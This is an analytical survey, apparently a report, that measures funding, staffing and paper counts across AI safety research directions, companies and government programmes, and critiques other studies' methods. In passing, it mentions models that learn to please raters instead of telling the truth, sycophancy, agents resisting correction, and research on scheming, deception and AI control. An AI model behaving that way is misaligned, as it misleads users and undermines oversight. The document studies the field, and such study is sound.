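At the field's average funding per paper, interpretability's 1,223 papers would correspond to about $38 million. Goodfire's $50 million round alone exceeds that. For a fair comparison, the average should also include venture capital for other directions. A rough calculation that includes it, and counts both of Goodfire's rounds, gives interpretability two to three times as much money as expected from its number of papers.

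AI companies also pay for interpretability research. McAleese's overview estimates that each Anthropic employee costs the company about $600,000 a year. If only 20 of its safety researchers worked on interpretability, they would cost $12 million a year, more than ten times the Genealogy's figure for interpretability over two decades. OpenAI also has an interpretability team, according to *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025).

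A donor might still have good reasons to fund interpretability. Goodfire's investors and Anthropic's managers won't necessarily pay a university group to check their companies' results. Independent interpretability research could therefore be short of money while the direction as a whole is not. Finding out would require sorting papers by funder.

### Did governance money grow 46-fold?

The Genealogy puts governance grants at $0.4 million in 2018 and $18.4 million in 2023, and describes the rise as an explosion after ChatGPT. Its series omits 2019, when Open Philanthropy committed $55 million to CSET, although the post mentions that grant elsewhere.

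The institute later received two more large grants, which Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* lists as $8 million in January 2021 and $38.9 million in August 2021. Together they are 13 times the $3.6 million that the Genealogy lists for all governance work that year. With the earlier grant, they total $101.9 million, which is consistent with CSET's statement that it had more than $100 million for 2019–2025.

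The table adds these grants to the Genealogy's series in two ways. The first counts each grant in the year Open Philanthropy awarded it, and the second spreads the grants equally over those seven years.

| Year | Genealogy's figure ($ million) | With CSET grants when awarded | With CSET grants spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2019 | not given | at least 55.0 | at least 14.6 |
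| 2020 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 16.1 |
| 2021 | 3.6 | 50.5 | 18.2 |
| 2022 | 10.3 | 10.3 | 24.9 |
| 2023 | 18.4 | 18.4 | 33.0 |

Spreading the grants better shows what governance researchers had to spend. The rise since 2018 is then even larger, at about 82-fold, mostly because it starts from only $0.4 million. From 2019 to 2023 the money little more than doubled. The big increase came in 2019, almost four years before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. That release was also too late to explain the increase in 2022.

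The Genealogy also finds that governance has more money than its papers would predict. This is only weak evidence that governance has more money than it can use, because policy institutes write for a different audience. CSET had more than 50 full-time staff and had produced over 120 reports by the time its funding passed $100 million.

### Did governments overtake philanthropists?

The Genealogy's itemised grants add up to $415.4 million from philanthropists, $339.0 million from governments and $9.2 million from a fund run by AI companies. In this count, governments gave more than Open Philanthropy, which gave $176.8 million, but less than philanthropists as a whole.

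The claim is more plausible for 2023 alone, but it depends on how much of Britain's £100 million is counted in that year. Britain announced the money in 2023, and the US National Science Foundation planned to spend $10 million, for a government total of about $135 million. Open Philanthropy gave about $46 million to AI safety, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $42.3 million to all its causes, for a total of about $88 million. Britain didn't spend its £100 million in one year, and spreading it over two years reduces the government total to about $73 million, less than the two philanthropic funders gave.

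Philanthropy then grew much faster than the Genealogy shows. The Genealogy's yearly series ends in 2024, the last year with available totals, and lists only $28 million from Open Philanthropy for that year. The funder, now called Coefficient Giving, has since reported committing $351 million in 2025 alone, more than all the government money in the dataset.

The dataset probably misses some government spending too. The UK institute's annual budget is about £50 million. Adding another three years of it would bring the government total to about $527 million, still only about half of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026. Governments became major funders in 2023 and made the field less dependent on one donor for a while, but they have not replaced philanthropists as its main source of grants.

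### When a direction becomes ordinary practice

A research direction can disappear from a map of AI safety because it succeeded. The clearest example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers from a language model and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Training then adjusts the language model to produce answers the reward model scores highly.

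RLHF grew out of safety research on how to give AI systems goals that are hard to write down. The Genealogy traces it to a 2016 list of safety problems and a 2017 paper whose authors included Paul Christiano and Jan Leike. It records no events for reward modelling after 2017 and no itemised grants at all, so the direction looks inactive on a map of events or grants.

Papers on RLHF and related methods rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025. AI companies had found that RLHF made their models more useful, and it became a standard part of training commercial chatbots. Other researchers developed simpler versions, such as direct preference optimisation, which learns from people's comparisons without a separate reward model. Donors had little reason to pay for something companies wanted anyway, and researchers could publish on it without mentioning safety.

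This makes it hard to say how large the field is. Adding all 1,777 papers to the 3,813 safety papers counted for 2025 would raise the total by 47% if none were already included. But many are about making chatbots more helpful or better at particular tasks. Others study safety problems with RLHF, such as models that learn to please the people rating them instead of telling the truth. A newcomer interested in how RLHF fails needs a count by purpose, which would include only the second kind of paper, because counting every paper that uses the method makes the subject look crowded.

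Agent foundations also has few recent events in the Genealogy, but for a different reason. Donors lost interest in abstract theory as language models improved, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute moved to other work. No AI company has made agent foundations part of its normal training process. Checking whether AI developers use a direction's methods helps distinguish an absorbed direction from an abandoned one. Gr ​ants and event counts don't show whether developers use those methods.

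Paper counts have this problem too, because researchers change what they call their work. *Alignment and Safety, Part One* describes a researcher who claimed to do "alignment, not that crazy safety stuff", and adds that the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier. A search for "AI safety" today could miss that researcher's papers even if the work had hardly changed.

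## Counting conference papers on safety and ethics

*Whose Safety?*, a study by Silva with Serena Oduro (2026), used a language model to read the abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025 and sort the papers by topic. Unlike a keyword search, this method can find papers that don't use the expected words. Machine learning researchers publish much of their best work at conferences, which review submissions as journals do in other sciences. Four of the ten conferences cover machine learning in general, three cover language technology, and three much smaller ones cover ethics and society.

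The number of safety papers rose from 34 in 2020, or 0.5% of all accepted papers, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. Most of the growth came after 2023, with the count rising from 160 that year to 580 in 2024. Papers on AI ethics, which covers harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy, rose from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025, the year safety papers overtook them.

### How the models sorted the papers

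The models put each paper into one of four classes: safety, ethics, reliability or general machine learning. Safety meant research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable AI systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk. Silva and Oduro think this definition is too narrow, but they used it because AI companies' safety frameworks and the field's research agendas use it, and because they wanted to see what it leaves out.

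The count also has rules for borderline cases. Interpretability research counts as safety if it gives general insight into how models work, and as ethics if it explains decisions to the people affected by them. Research on social bias in language models counts as ethics unless the paper treats bias mainly as a safety problem. Research on fooling a model counts as safety if the target is a language model, and as reliability if it is an image classifier.

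A cheap model first screened every title and abstract and picked out 8,374 possible safety or ethics papers, including uncertain cases. A second model, with longer instructions, then removed papers that mentioned safety or ethics only in passing. This cut the safety papers from 3,172 to 2,182.

Silva and Oduro checked the results by having a model from a different company repeat both stages on samples. The two models agreed on 98% of papers in the first stage and 85% in the second. The 85% overstates how well they agreed, because most papers pass the second stage and two models would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this and is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. It was 0.89 for the first stage and 0.46 for the second. One of the researchers then judged all 131 disagreements on the labels that mattered most and sided with the original label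 in 73% of them. Nobody checked the papers on which both models agreed, so any mistakes the models shared remain.

The weaker second stage has a large effect on the measured growth. Silva and Oduro report that it lowers safety's share by about 1.5 to 2 percentage points each year. Without it, the share would have risen from roughly 2% to 8%, a fourfold increase instead of a thirteenfold one. Safety research clearly grew much faster than the conferences, but how much faster depends on how strictly the count excludes papers that mention safety only in passing.

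### A falling share of a growing field

The second model also assigned each safety paper a main topic. Between 2020 and 2025, interpretability fell from 55.9% to 32.5% of safety papers, and agent foundations fell from 17.6% to 0.6%. The combined share of robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling, which cover attacking, constraining and testing models, rose from 18% to 60%. Multiplying these shares by each year's total number of safety papers gives the approximate number of papers on each topic.

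| Topic | 2020 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability and monitoring | 19 papers (55.9%) | 417 papers (32.5%) | 22-fold |
| Robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling | 6 papers (18%) | 769 papers (60%) | about 130-fold |
| Agent foundations | 6 papers (17.6%) | 8 papers (0.6%) | 1.3-fold |
| Everything else | 3 papers (9%) | 88 papers (7%) | about 30-fold |
| All safety papers | 34 papers | 1,282 papers | 38-fold |

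Interpretability's output grew 22-fold, but its share fell by two-fifths because the whole field grew 38-fold. Even a topic that grew 30-fold would have lost a fifth of its share.

The number of agent foundations papers didn't fall, although Silva and Oduro write that the area "almost disappeared". They found 37 over the six years, which leaves 23 for 2021 through 2024, or about six a year. The area stayed the same size while the field grew. The conferences also accepted almost three times as many papers in 2025 as in 2020, so agent foundations lost about half its share of all machine learning research.

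For someone choosing an area, the number of papers matters more than the share, because the value of joining depends on how many people already work there. If papers are a fair guide to people, interpretability is far more crowded than in 2020, even though its share of papers has fallen. Agent foundations is about as crowded as before. Changes in share are more useful for seeing where new work went. The yearly total grew by 1,248 papers, of which about 400 were on interpretability and two on agent foundations.

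The 2020 shares are also fragile, because one paper more or less changes them by three percentage points. Silva and Oduro warn against relying on shares from years with fewer than 50 safety papers. The fall in interpretability's share is probably too large to be due to chance, but the 17.6% for agent foundations is based on only six papers.

The rule about image classifiers exaggerates the rise in robustness work. A 2020 paper on fooling an image classifier doesn't count as safety, but a 2025 paper that tries similar attacks on a chatbot does. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, which covers three of the same conferences, shows a different trend, with adversarial robustness the largest topic from 2020 to 2022 and interpretability overtaking it in 2023. Interpretability therefore started in first place in only one of the two counts, but it is first over the whole period in both.

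### What other definitions find

The two counts agree closely on the total. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* found 744 safety papers in 2025, or 6.1% of those accepted. The share was 8.3% at the two conferences it covers that had published their 2026 papers. The agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because both counts used nearly the same four classes, and both used models from the same developer, DeepSeek.

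Broader definitions obscure the rapid growth of safety research. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts papers on "responsible AI", which includes privacy, fairness and transparency as well as safety and security. It found 1,521 at six conferences in 2025, up 19% in a year. At the four general conferences, their share was about 8%, roughly the same as in 2019.

The AI Index identifies papers by keyword, which probably misses many of them. At the seven general conferences in Silva and Oduro's study, safety and ethics together made up 10.6% of papers in 2025, even without the reliability class. The index covers a somewhat different set of conferences, but its broader definition should have produced a larger share. The index's count for the United States fell from 788 papers in 2024 to exactly half that, 394, in 2025, while its count for China rose from 322 to 812. A change in how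 the index assigns papers to countries may partly explain such a large reversal in one year.

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project at Georgetown University, looks at research from many sources besides conferences. Its definition, set out in *How we define AI safety*, covers research on making AI systems do their intended job in the real world with few harmful side effects, including work on bias, robustness and explainability. It usually excludes policy research, most work on privacy, and research agendas, so it would probably leave out the 2016 list of safety problems from which work on RLHF grew.

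ETO's *AI safety*, the current edition of its count, covers English-language articles from 2019 to 2024. It gives no total, but the 11,829 articles with an American author were 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 articles. The same calculation with ETO's figures for all AI research gives about 1.8 million articles, so safety's share is about 3%. The previous edition, *Still a drop in the bucket*, found about 45,000 articles for 2018–2023, or 2% of AI research.

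| Count | What it covers | What it counts | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silva | Ten conferences | Safety, narrowly defined | 1,282 papers in 2025 (6.4%) |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* | Three conferences | Safety, narrowly defined | 744 papers in 2025 (6.1%) |
| Stanford HAI | Six conferences | Responsible AI | 1,521 papers in 2025 (about 8% at general conferences) |
| ETO | English-language articles | Safety, broadly defined | About 56,000 articles in 2019–2024 (about 3%) |

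In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) examined what research a broad definition of AI safety includes. They searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research for AI papers with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and added papers connected to 11 influential ones. From the 2,783 results, they chose 383 whose stated motivation included a need for safe AI and read them in full.

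Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted the papers by eight kinds of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, which can, for example, make a classifier fail when its training data contain wrong labels. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, including agents that resist correction and theoretical work on superintelligence. They conclude that AI safety continues a long tradition of safety engineering in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They think presenting it as a project about human extinction may exclude researchers who have other reasons for doing the work, mislead the public, and turn people who doubt such predictions against safety measures in general. They still consider extinction an important subject for research.

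The review shows that the research is varied, but not how large each part of the field is now. Its search for "robust" was bound to return many papers on noise and outliers. The search also ended on 1 November 2023, while about 85% of the safety papers in Silva and Oduro's study come from 2024 and 2025.

### Do safety and ethics researchers work together?

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied who writes papers with whom. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. The set lacks the 2025 papers from NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest conferences. They searched for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to discard papers mainly about something else, which left 6,442. About 45% of these matched only safety keywords, 46% only ethics keywords, and 9% both.

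Each author was scored by the keywords in their papers. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics. Roytburg and Miller infer that the two communities are split by a "schism", with a few people connecting them, and that social and institutional barriers separate them more than differences in ideas do. They recommend tests that measure safety and fairness together, conferences with reviewers from both fields, and shared methods. For instance, interpretability could help auditors look for discrimination, and ethics researchers' experience with involving the public could help decide which values an AI system should follow.

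The 83% probably exaggerates the separation. When two people write a paper together, its keywords count towards both their scores, which makes their scores more similar. Someone whose papers are all about safety can't have a co-author whose papers are all about ethics, because their joint paper would have to be both. The 17% of collaborations between the two sides must therefore involve people with mixed scores, who make up 51% of the authors in this network. Roytburg and Miller's figures are consistent only if the calculation places each of these people on one side.

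A second analysis avoids most of this problem by linking papers that share an author. It labels each paper from that paper's own text, so the method doesn't make linked papers look alike. Researchers tend to stay in one field, though many cross over. In total, 71.2% of links connect papers in the same field, compared with about 42% if papers were linked at random.

The evidence that a few people connect the two fields is weaker. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers, but the figure was still 86.4% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random. Most research communities have a few very well-connected authors, so we can learn little about this divide in particular from the result. Chains of at most five steps link 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, fewer than the 21.5% expected by chance.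 But they link only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers, so ethics researchers are also far apart from one another.

Roytburg and Miller's results also depend on where they draw the boundary. Silva and Oduro matched 4,317 papers that appear in both studies. Of these, 81% of the papers that Roytburg and Miller call ethics are also in Silva and Oduro's ethics class, but only 27% of the papers that Roytburg and Miller call safety are in the safety class. Silva and Oduro put most of the remaining safety papers in reliability or general machine learning.

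### Does ethics belong in the safety portfolio?

This argument predates these counts. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reported in 2024 that "AI safety" had come to include harms such as bias, a change that some people in the field criticised and others praised.

Silva and Oduro argue that the narrow boundary does harm. Companies' safety frameworks set thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but most set none for discrimination, with NVIDIA's and Cohere's the two exceptions they name. The frameworks influence which tests researchers build, and those tests influence which problems get funding. AI systems already harm Black people. A widely studied health algorithm referred too few Black patients for extra care, and language models are biased against speakers of African American English.

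Silva and Oduro draw on the philosopher Sylvia Wynter to argue that Western thought treats the white, middle-class man as if he stood for all humanity. As a result, they argue, a danger that could reach him counts as a catastrophe, while a harm that falls mainly on Black people counts as bias, however serious it is. Following other critics, they also trace part of the safety movement's thinking to eugenics. Even if that history is right, it doesn't determine what a count of safety research should include today.

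Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mention race and none names Black communities. The sorting rules weaken this evidence because they put most papers on social bias in the ethics class. Silva and Oduro acknowledge this problem and offer a measure that doesn't depend on the classes. Of 254 papers focused on race, only three describe racial harm in the language of safety.

The best evidence that ethics papers can be safety research comes from studies of harm caused by safety methods. Several papers show that filters for toxic language, and training meant to make models behave well, work worse for speakers of African American English. The researchers published these results as ethics, but the papers belong in any count of safety research because they show safety methods failing some of the people they should protect.

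Critics also argue that work on distant catastrophes takes money, talent and attention from people whom AI is harming now. The number of ethics papers nearly quadrupled between 2020 and 2025, growing faster than the conferences did. Ethics research could still have lost funding or political attention, which these studies don't measure.

One reason to count work on catastrophic risk separately is the stakes. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argued in 2023 that human extinction would make every other problem with AI irrelevant. Even readers who reject that as a reason to ignore present harms may want to know how many people are trying to prevent extinction, which a merged total doesn't show. Silva and Oduro found only 28 papers on AI control, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, and biological risk, or 1.3% of the safety papers and 0.04% of all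 the papers they examined.

The 28 papers are a minimum, since each paper has only one main topic and much interpretability research also aims to prevent loss of control. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* found 101 papers on the same four subjects, partly because it includes 2026. It was also meant to score every safety paper for its relevance to existential risk, but language models were poor at this and people sometimes contradicted one another, so the number of papers that would help prevent a catastrophe is still unknown.

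The two fields also use different skills and evidence. Almost 94% of safety papers rely on automated measurements of models, and only 1% study people. About 10% of ethics papers study people, and ethics researchers more often audit systems already in use. A combined total would make a shortage of one kind of researcher hard to see.

Separate counts are better for anyone looking for neglected work, and they also serve the critics' purpose. Only 77 papers in the whole study name Black or African-diaspora communities, and a single figure for responsible AI would hide both these papers and the 28 on catastrophic risk.

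### Work that never reaches a conference

All the conference counts miss rejected and unsubmitted papers. Silva and Oduro also leave out the separate conference sections for datasets and benchmarks, which probably lowers their count for evaluations, since new safety tests are often benchmarks. *A genealogy of AI safety* searched preprints and found 3,813 safety papers in 2025, three times as many as Silva and Oduro, though it used a different definition.

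Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review excludes LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two websites where researchers post and criticise new ideas. AI companies also publish much of their safety work as reports on their own websites. A new topic can therefore have almost no conference papers even when people are working on it. Silva and Oduro found two papers on AI control in six years. Yet McAleese counted 11 people working on it in 2025, and Coefficient Giving's grantmakers recommended more than $70 million for Redwood Research, which specialises in it.

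Policy research is the largest gap in this count. Silva and Oduro classify 28 safety papers as governance and policy, and they count another 183 papers on governance and law under ethics. Reports from policy institutes such as CSET appear in neither group. Governance, policy research and advocacy account for about 45% of the people in McAleese's census, but governance and policy make up 1.3% of the safety papers.

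## Safety work inside AI companies and governments

Much of the safety work that conference counts miss is done inside AI companies, which fund it themselves and publish only part of it. This in-house work may be the largest part of the safety portfolio. Olson (2026) made a rough outside estimate of its staffing in a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of the column, gives the estimate as about 373 full-time staff across OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. At $600,000 per person per year, McAleese's estimate for an Anthropic employee, they would cost about $224 million a year. For comparison, Coefficient Giving granted $157 million for technical AI safety in 2025.

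On these figures, companies probably spend more on technical research than any single philanthropic funder did in 2025. It is much less certain that they also account for most of the whole portfolio. The funders in Manifund's digest expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. To match that, companies would have to spend about $5 million a year on each of the 373 people, including computing power. Outsiders can't check this because the largest companies don't publish their safety headcounts or budgets.

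### How many people the companies employ

For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI developers, the Future of Life Institute asked each company in a survey to list its technical safety teams and give their approximate size in full-time equivalents, counting each person once. The table compares the July 2026 answers with those in the two previous editions.

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
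|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | no number | no number | no number |
| Anthropic | no survey response | no number | no number |
| Google DeepMind | no survey response | no number | no number |
| Meta | no survey response | no survey response | no number |
| xAI | 4 | no number | no survey response |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | "confidential" | 20–30 | 10 or more |

Only two companies, both among the smaller ones, give staff numbers. In the July 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), xAI reported that three people combined long-term research with work such as preventing jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), and a fourth worked only on product safety. A year later, the index's expert reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

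Z.ai changed which staff it counted between December 2025 and July 2026, so the apparent fall of half or more may not mean that its safety teams shrank. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gives the December count, which included the company's evaluation, safety and post-training teams. Post-training turns a raw model into a usable assistant, and much of that work has little to do with safety. In July, Z.ai counted only its Safety Center, which works on immediate product safety, and gave a minimum of "10+" rather than an exact number.

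OpenAI's latest answer names eight "subteams and projects", including interpretability, dangerous capability evaluations, and safety oversight and control. One project may have two people and another thirty, so the list doesn't give a headcount. OpenAI also disbanded its superalignment team in May 2024 and its AGI readiness team that October. Some members left the company, but deleting both teams from a map of the field would leave out anyone who continued similar work under another name.

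Outside estimates do not fill this gap well. Mentat puts about 200 of the 373 people at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, which leaves about 170 for Anthropic and Google DeepMind together. The *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists 70 technical staff for those two companies. Replacing that 70 with 170 would raise its technical total by about a sixth, although some of the difference may come from hiring between September 2025 and March 2026. It is also unclear whether Olson counts only alignment researchers as safety staff or also includes people who attack models to find their weaknesses, content moderators and policy staff.

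The 373 people are 3.4% of the four companies' more than 11,000 employees. The 11,000 include people in sales, law and recruitment, so this share does not measure how the amount of safety research compares with the amount of research that makes models more capable. If most of the 373 are researchers, safety's share of the research staff must be higher than 3.4%.

### What the companies publish

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), a study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, is the most detailed breakdown of company safety papers, though it is now mainly of historical interest. It covers 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and assigns each to one category. The study included research that could help developers build systems unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or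 misuse. A paper qualified if it was on a company's website or its first author worked there.

| Category | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | 39% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | 4% |
| Honest AI | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design | 2 | 3% |
| Unlearning | 2 | 3% |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 | 1% |
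| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 0% |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | 0 | 0% |

Enhancing human feedback covers RLHF and methods for supervising models on tasks that people struggle to judge. Safety by design is the attempt to build systems that are safe from the start, for instance with mathematical proofs of how they will behave. Unlearning removes dangerous abilities from a model. Model organisms are models that researchers train to deceive or misbehave so they can test safety methods on them.

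Delaney and colleagues also considered how reputation, regulation and making products more useful might motivate companies to do each kind of research. RLHF makes products more useful, which helps explain the 31 papers. They expected incentives to remain weak for model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design, and concluded that these areas might progress slowly without outside money. They did not include controlling untrusted AIs among these areas, although it had no papers either.

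By 2026 some of these gaps had begun to close. OpenAI listed oversight and control among its safety teams and projects. Anthropic's fellowship programme offered mentoring on model organisms and AI control. Google DeepMind joined Schmidt Sciences and other funders in a call for research on multi-agent safety, worth up to $10 million in total. The Anthropic and Google DeepMind examples are support for outside researchers, so they aren't evidence of large teams inside the companies.

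The Future of Life Institute provides newer paper counts. The counts include research that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from misalignment or misuse. They exclude work on capabilities, work on hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), and the documents that companies release with each model.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
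| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 22 | 40 | 41 | 24 |

The list has no papers from xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. Z.ai has at least ten safety staff, though, which shows that a paper count can be a poor measure of a team that works on products.

Company output barely changed between 2024 and 2025, while the number of safety papers in Silva and Oduro's conference study more than doubled. Companies may have published a smaller share of their work, or outsiders may have expanded faster. The list could also be responsible, because its standards may differ slightly between the two halves of 2025. Zach Stein-Perlman of the project AI Lab Watch compiled it up to July 2025, and the institute then took over.

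### Companies compared with universities

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) used a much broader definition. It collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and classified 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). A keyword search removed about half the papers, and a language model then removed about two-thirds of the rest.

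A language model also placed each safety paper in one of eight categories:

- testing and evaluation
- alignment before deployment
- risks after deployment, and traits such as persuasiveness
- ethics and bias
- multi-agent and agentic safety
- interpretability and transparency
- policy and governance
- privacy and security

Large research papers often have authors from several institutions, so Strauss and colleagues used fractional counting. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, one at Stanford and one at a university outside the study, OpenAI receives half a paper, Stanford receives a quarter, and the remaining quarter is not counted.

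| Measure | Companies | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and reliability papers, counted whole | 383 | 795 |
| Safety and reliability papers, counted fractionally | 255 | 438 |
| Other generative AI papers, counted fractionally | 1,272 | 3,140 |
| Safety and reliability as a share of the fractional total | 17% | 12% |

Fractional counting raises the companies' share of the safety papers from 33% to 37%, because the university papers have more co-authors from elsewhere. The study labels the third row "all generative AI", but the totals it gives elsewhere, 1,527 and 3,578, match that row only if the safety papers are added to it. On this measure, safety makes up a slightly larger share of companies' published research than of universities'.

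The 255 and 438 papers don't show how safety research divides between industry and academia as a whole, since thousands of other universities are missing from the count. The sources also differ by company, since Strauss and colleagues included research posts from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites but did not collect papers from Meta's.

Companies increasingly concentrated their research on alignment and testing. They did little research on policy, AI agents or risks after deployment, and universities did most of the research on ethics and bias. Strauss and colleagues attribute this pattern partly to commercial incentives, since a company has little reason to publicise harm caused by its own products, and partly to the influence of ideas about existential risk.

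The categories make the concentration look somewhat greater than it is. Alignment includes making models "functional, helpful, and harmless", which describes much ordinary product development. The study gave each paper only one label and put several papers on sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with its user) under alignment, although it also gives sycophancy as an example of a risk after deployment.

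A separate keyword search for high-risk subjects such as medicine, finance, persuasion and misinformation matched 67 company papers and 217 university papers, or 4% and 6% of their generative AI research. On this measure, universities do only a little better than companies, which Strauss and colleagues say "severely neglect" these risks. The gap is larger for some subjects, such as medical settings, on which companies published nine papers and universities 53. Companies published relatively more on factual and coding errors, with 24 papers to the universities' 28, probably because such errors make a product harder to sell.

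Outsiders can't easily make up for the missing research, because the companies hold the records of how people use their models. Strauss and colleagues propose giving approved researchers access to some of those records, with legal protection for both the researchers and the companies. This access could help research on deployed systems more than hiring more people without data to study.

### Research that companies keep private

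Delaney and colleagues give several reasons why safety research may stay unpublished. Publishing it can help competitors build more capable models or help attackers get around safeguards. The research may also have national security implications. Sometimes the researchers don't want to spend time writing a paper.

In an online discussion of *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, one commenter took the small number of company papers as a sign that most safety research happens elsewhere. Another replied that counting papers was a poor way to settle the question, but thought outside researchers had probably contributed more to safety progress overall. Both could be right about published research and still know little about the total, which includes unpublished work.

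Secrecy also makes it hard to measure what share of a company's research is about safety. Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used a language model to classify 59 posts on OpenAI's website, 86 on Anthropic's and 233 Google DeepMind papers by title alone. It found that safety's share was rising at OpenAI and falling at Anthropic. However, the Future of Life Institute counted more safety papers from Anthropic in 2025 than the year before, and fewer from OpenAI. These results are compatible if Anthropic's other publications grew faster than its safety papers, and OpenAI's other publications fell faster than its safety papers.

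A commenter pointed out that Finke's search had missed a separate Anthropic website for alignment research, which would make Anthropic's share look too low. Others noted that companies rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable, so outsiders can't calculate what share of a company's research is about safety. A company could raise its apparent safety share by keeping more of its other research secret.

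### Government programmes

Governments give less in grants than philanthropists, but they also employ researchers and can access models that other outsiders can't. The table combines programme details from Manifund with budget and staff figures from the earlier counts.

| Programme | Recorded money | Staff in the 2025 headcount | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | about £50 million a year | 75 | Testing models, research and policy |
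| Alignment Project (UK) | over £27 million in total | no figure | Grants for independent alignment research |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US) | no figure | 10 | Standards and model testing |
| AI Forge (US) | about $1.5 million per award | no figure | University research on interpretability, control, robustness and assurance |
| Canada's programme | $36.5 million over five years | no figure | Classed as evaluations in *A genealogy of AI safety* |
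| European AI Office | $9.8 million | 50 | Overseeing general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act |

The British figures come to about £670,000 a year per employee. Either the headcount missed many staff, or much of the budget pays for other things, such as computing power and outside research. The European figures come to less than $200,000 per employee for a single year, so the $9.8 million is unlikely to be the office's whole budget. Neither the staff count nor the recorded money is enough on its own to judge either programme's size. Canada's programme receives about $7.3 million a year, which one ordinary grant from Coefficient Giving could exceed.

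AI Forge is a joint programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency, and the National Science Foundation. Abstracts for its second round were due on 6 November 2026, and only American universities could apply. The awards last one year, which suits groups that already have staff better than those that would have to recruit. At an assumed $250,000 per researcher, one award would pay for six people. Manifund gives the size of the awards but not their number, which would be needed to estimate how much the programme adds to the field.

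The Alignment Project combines government and private money. The UK AI Security Institute created it, and its backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. In February 2026, OpenAI committed $7.5 million, roughly a fifth of the £27 million pool. Counting the whole pool as government spending would therefore overstate what the British government pays.

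Apart from this project, companies give outside researchers fairly little money. The industry's AI Safety Fund began in October 2023 with "$10 million+" and appears to be winding down. The Future of Life Institute reports that Google DeepMind has a research fund of $5–15 million a year, but its source is an outside directory of grants, not the company. Even $15 million would be less than a tenth of what Coefficient Giving gave for technical research in 2025.

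Model testing is probably the governments' most distinctive contribution, and much of it stays private. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, the British and American institutes tested the model's safeguards and its abilities in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI also showed the British institute prototype safeguards and the written reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse. In China, Z.ai had a government research academy, CAICT, test its model for general safety problems.

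In the 2026 survey, OpenAI said that some outside testers prefer to keep their full findings private, as with certain British and American government tests. A count of published evaluations would therefore miss some of the tests done with the best access. Stanford HAI reports that companies also became less transparent in 2025 about foundation models, the large models on which many products are built, after improving the year before.

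### When AI systems do the research

Even an accurate headcount would now leave out the work done by AI models. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised the work, and the estimate was based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

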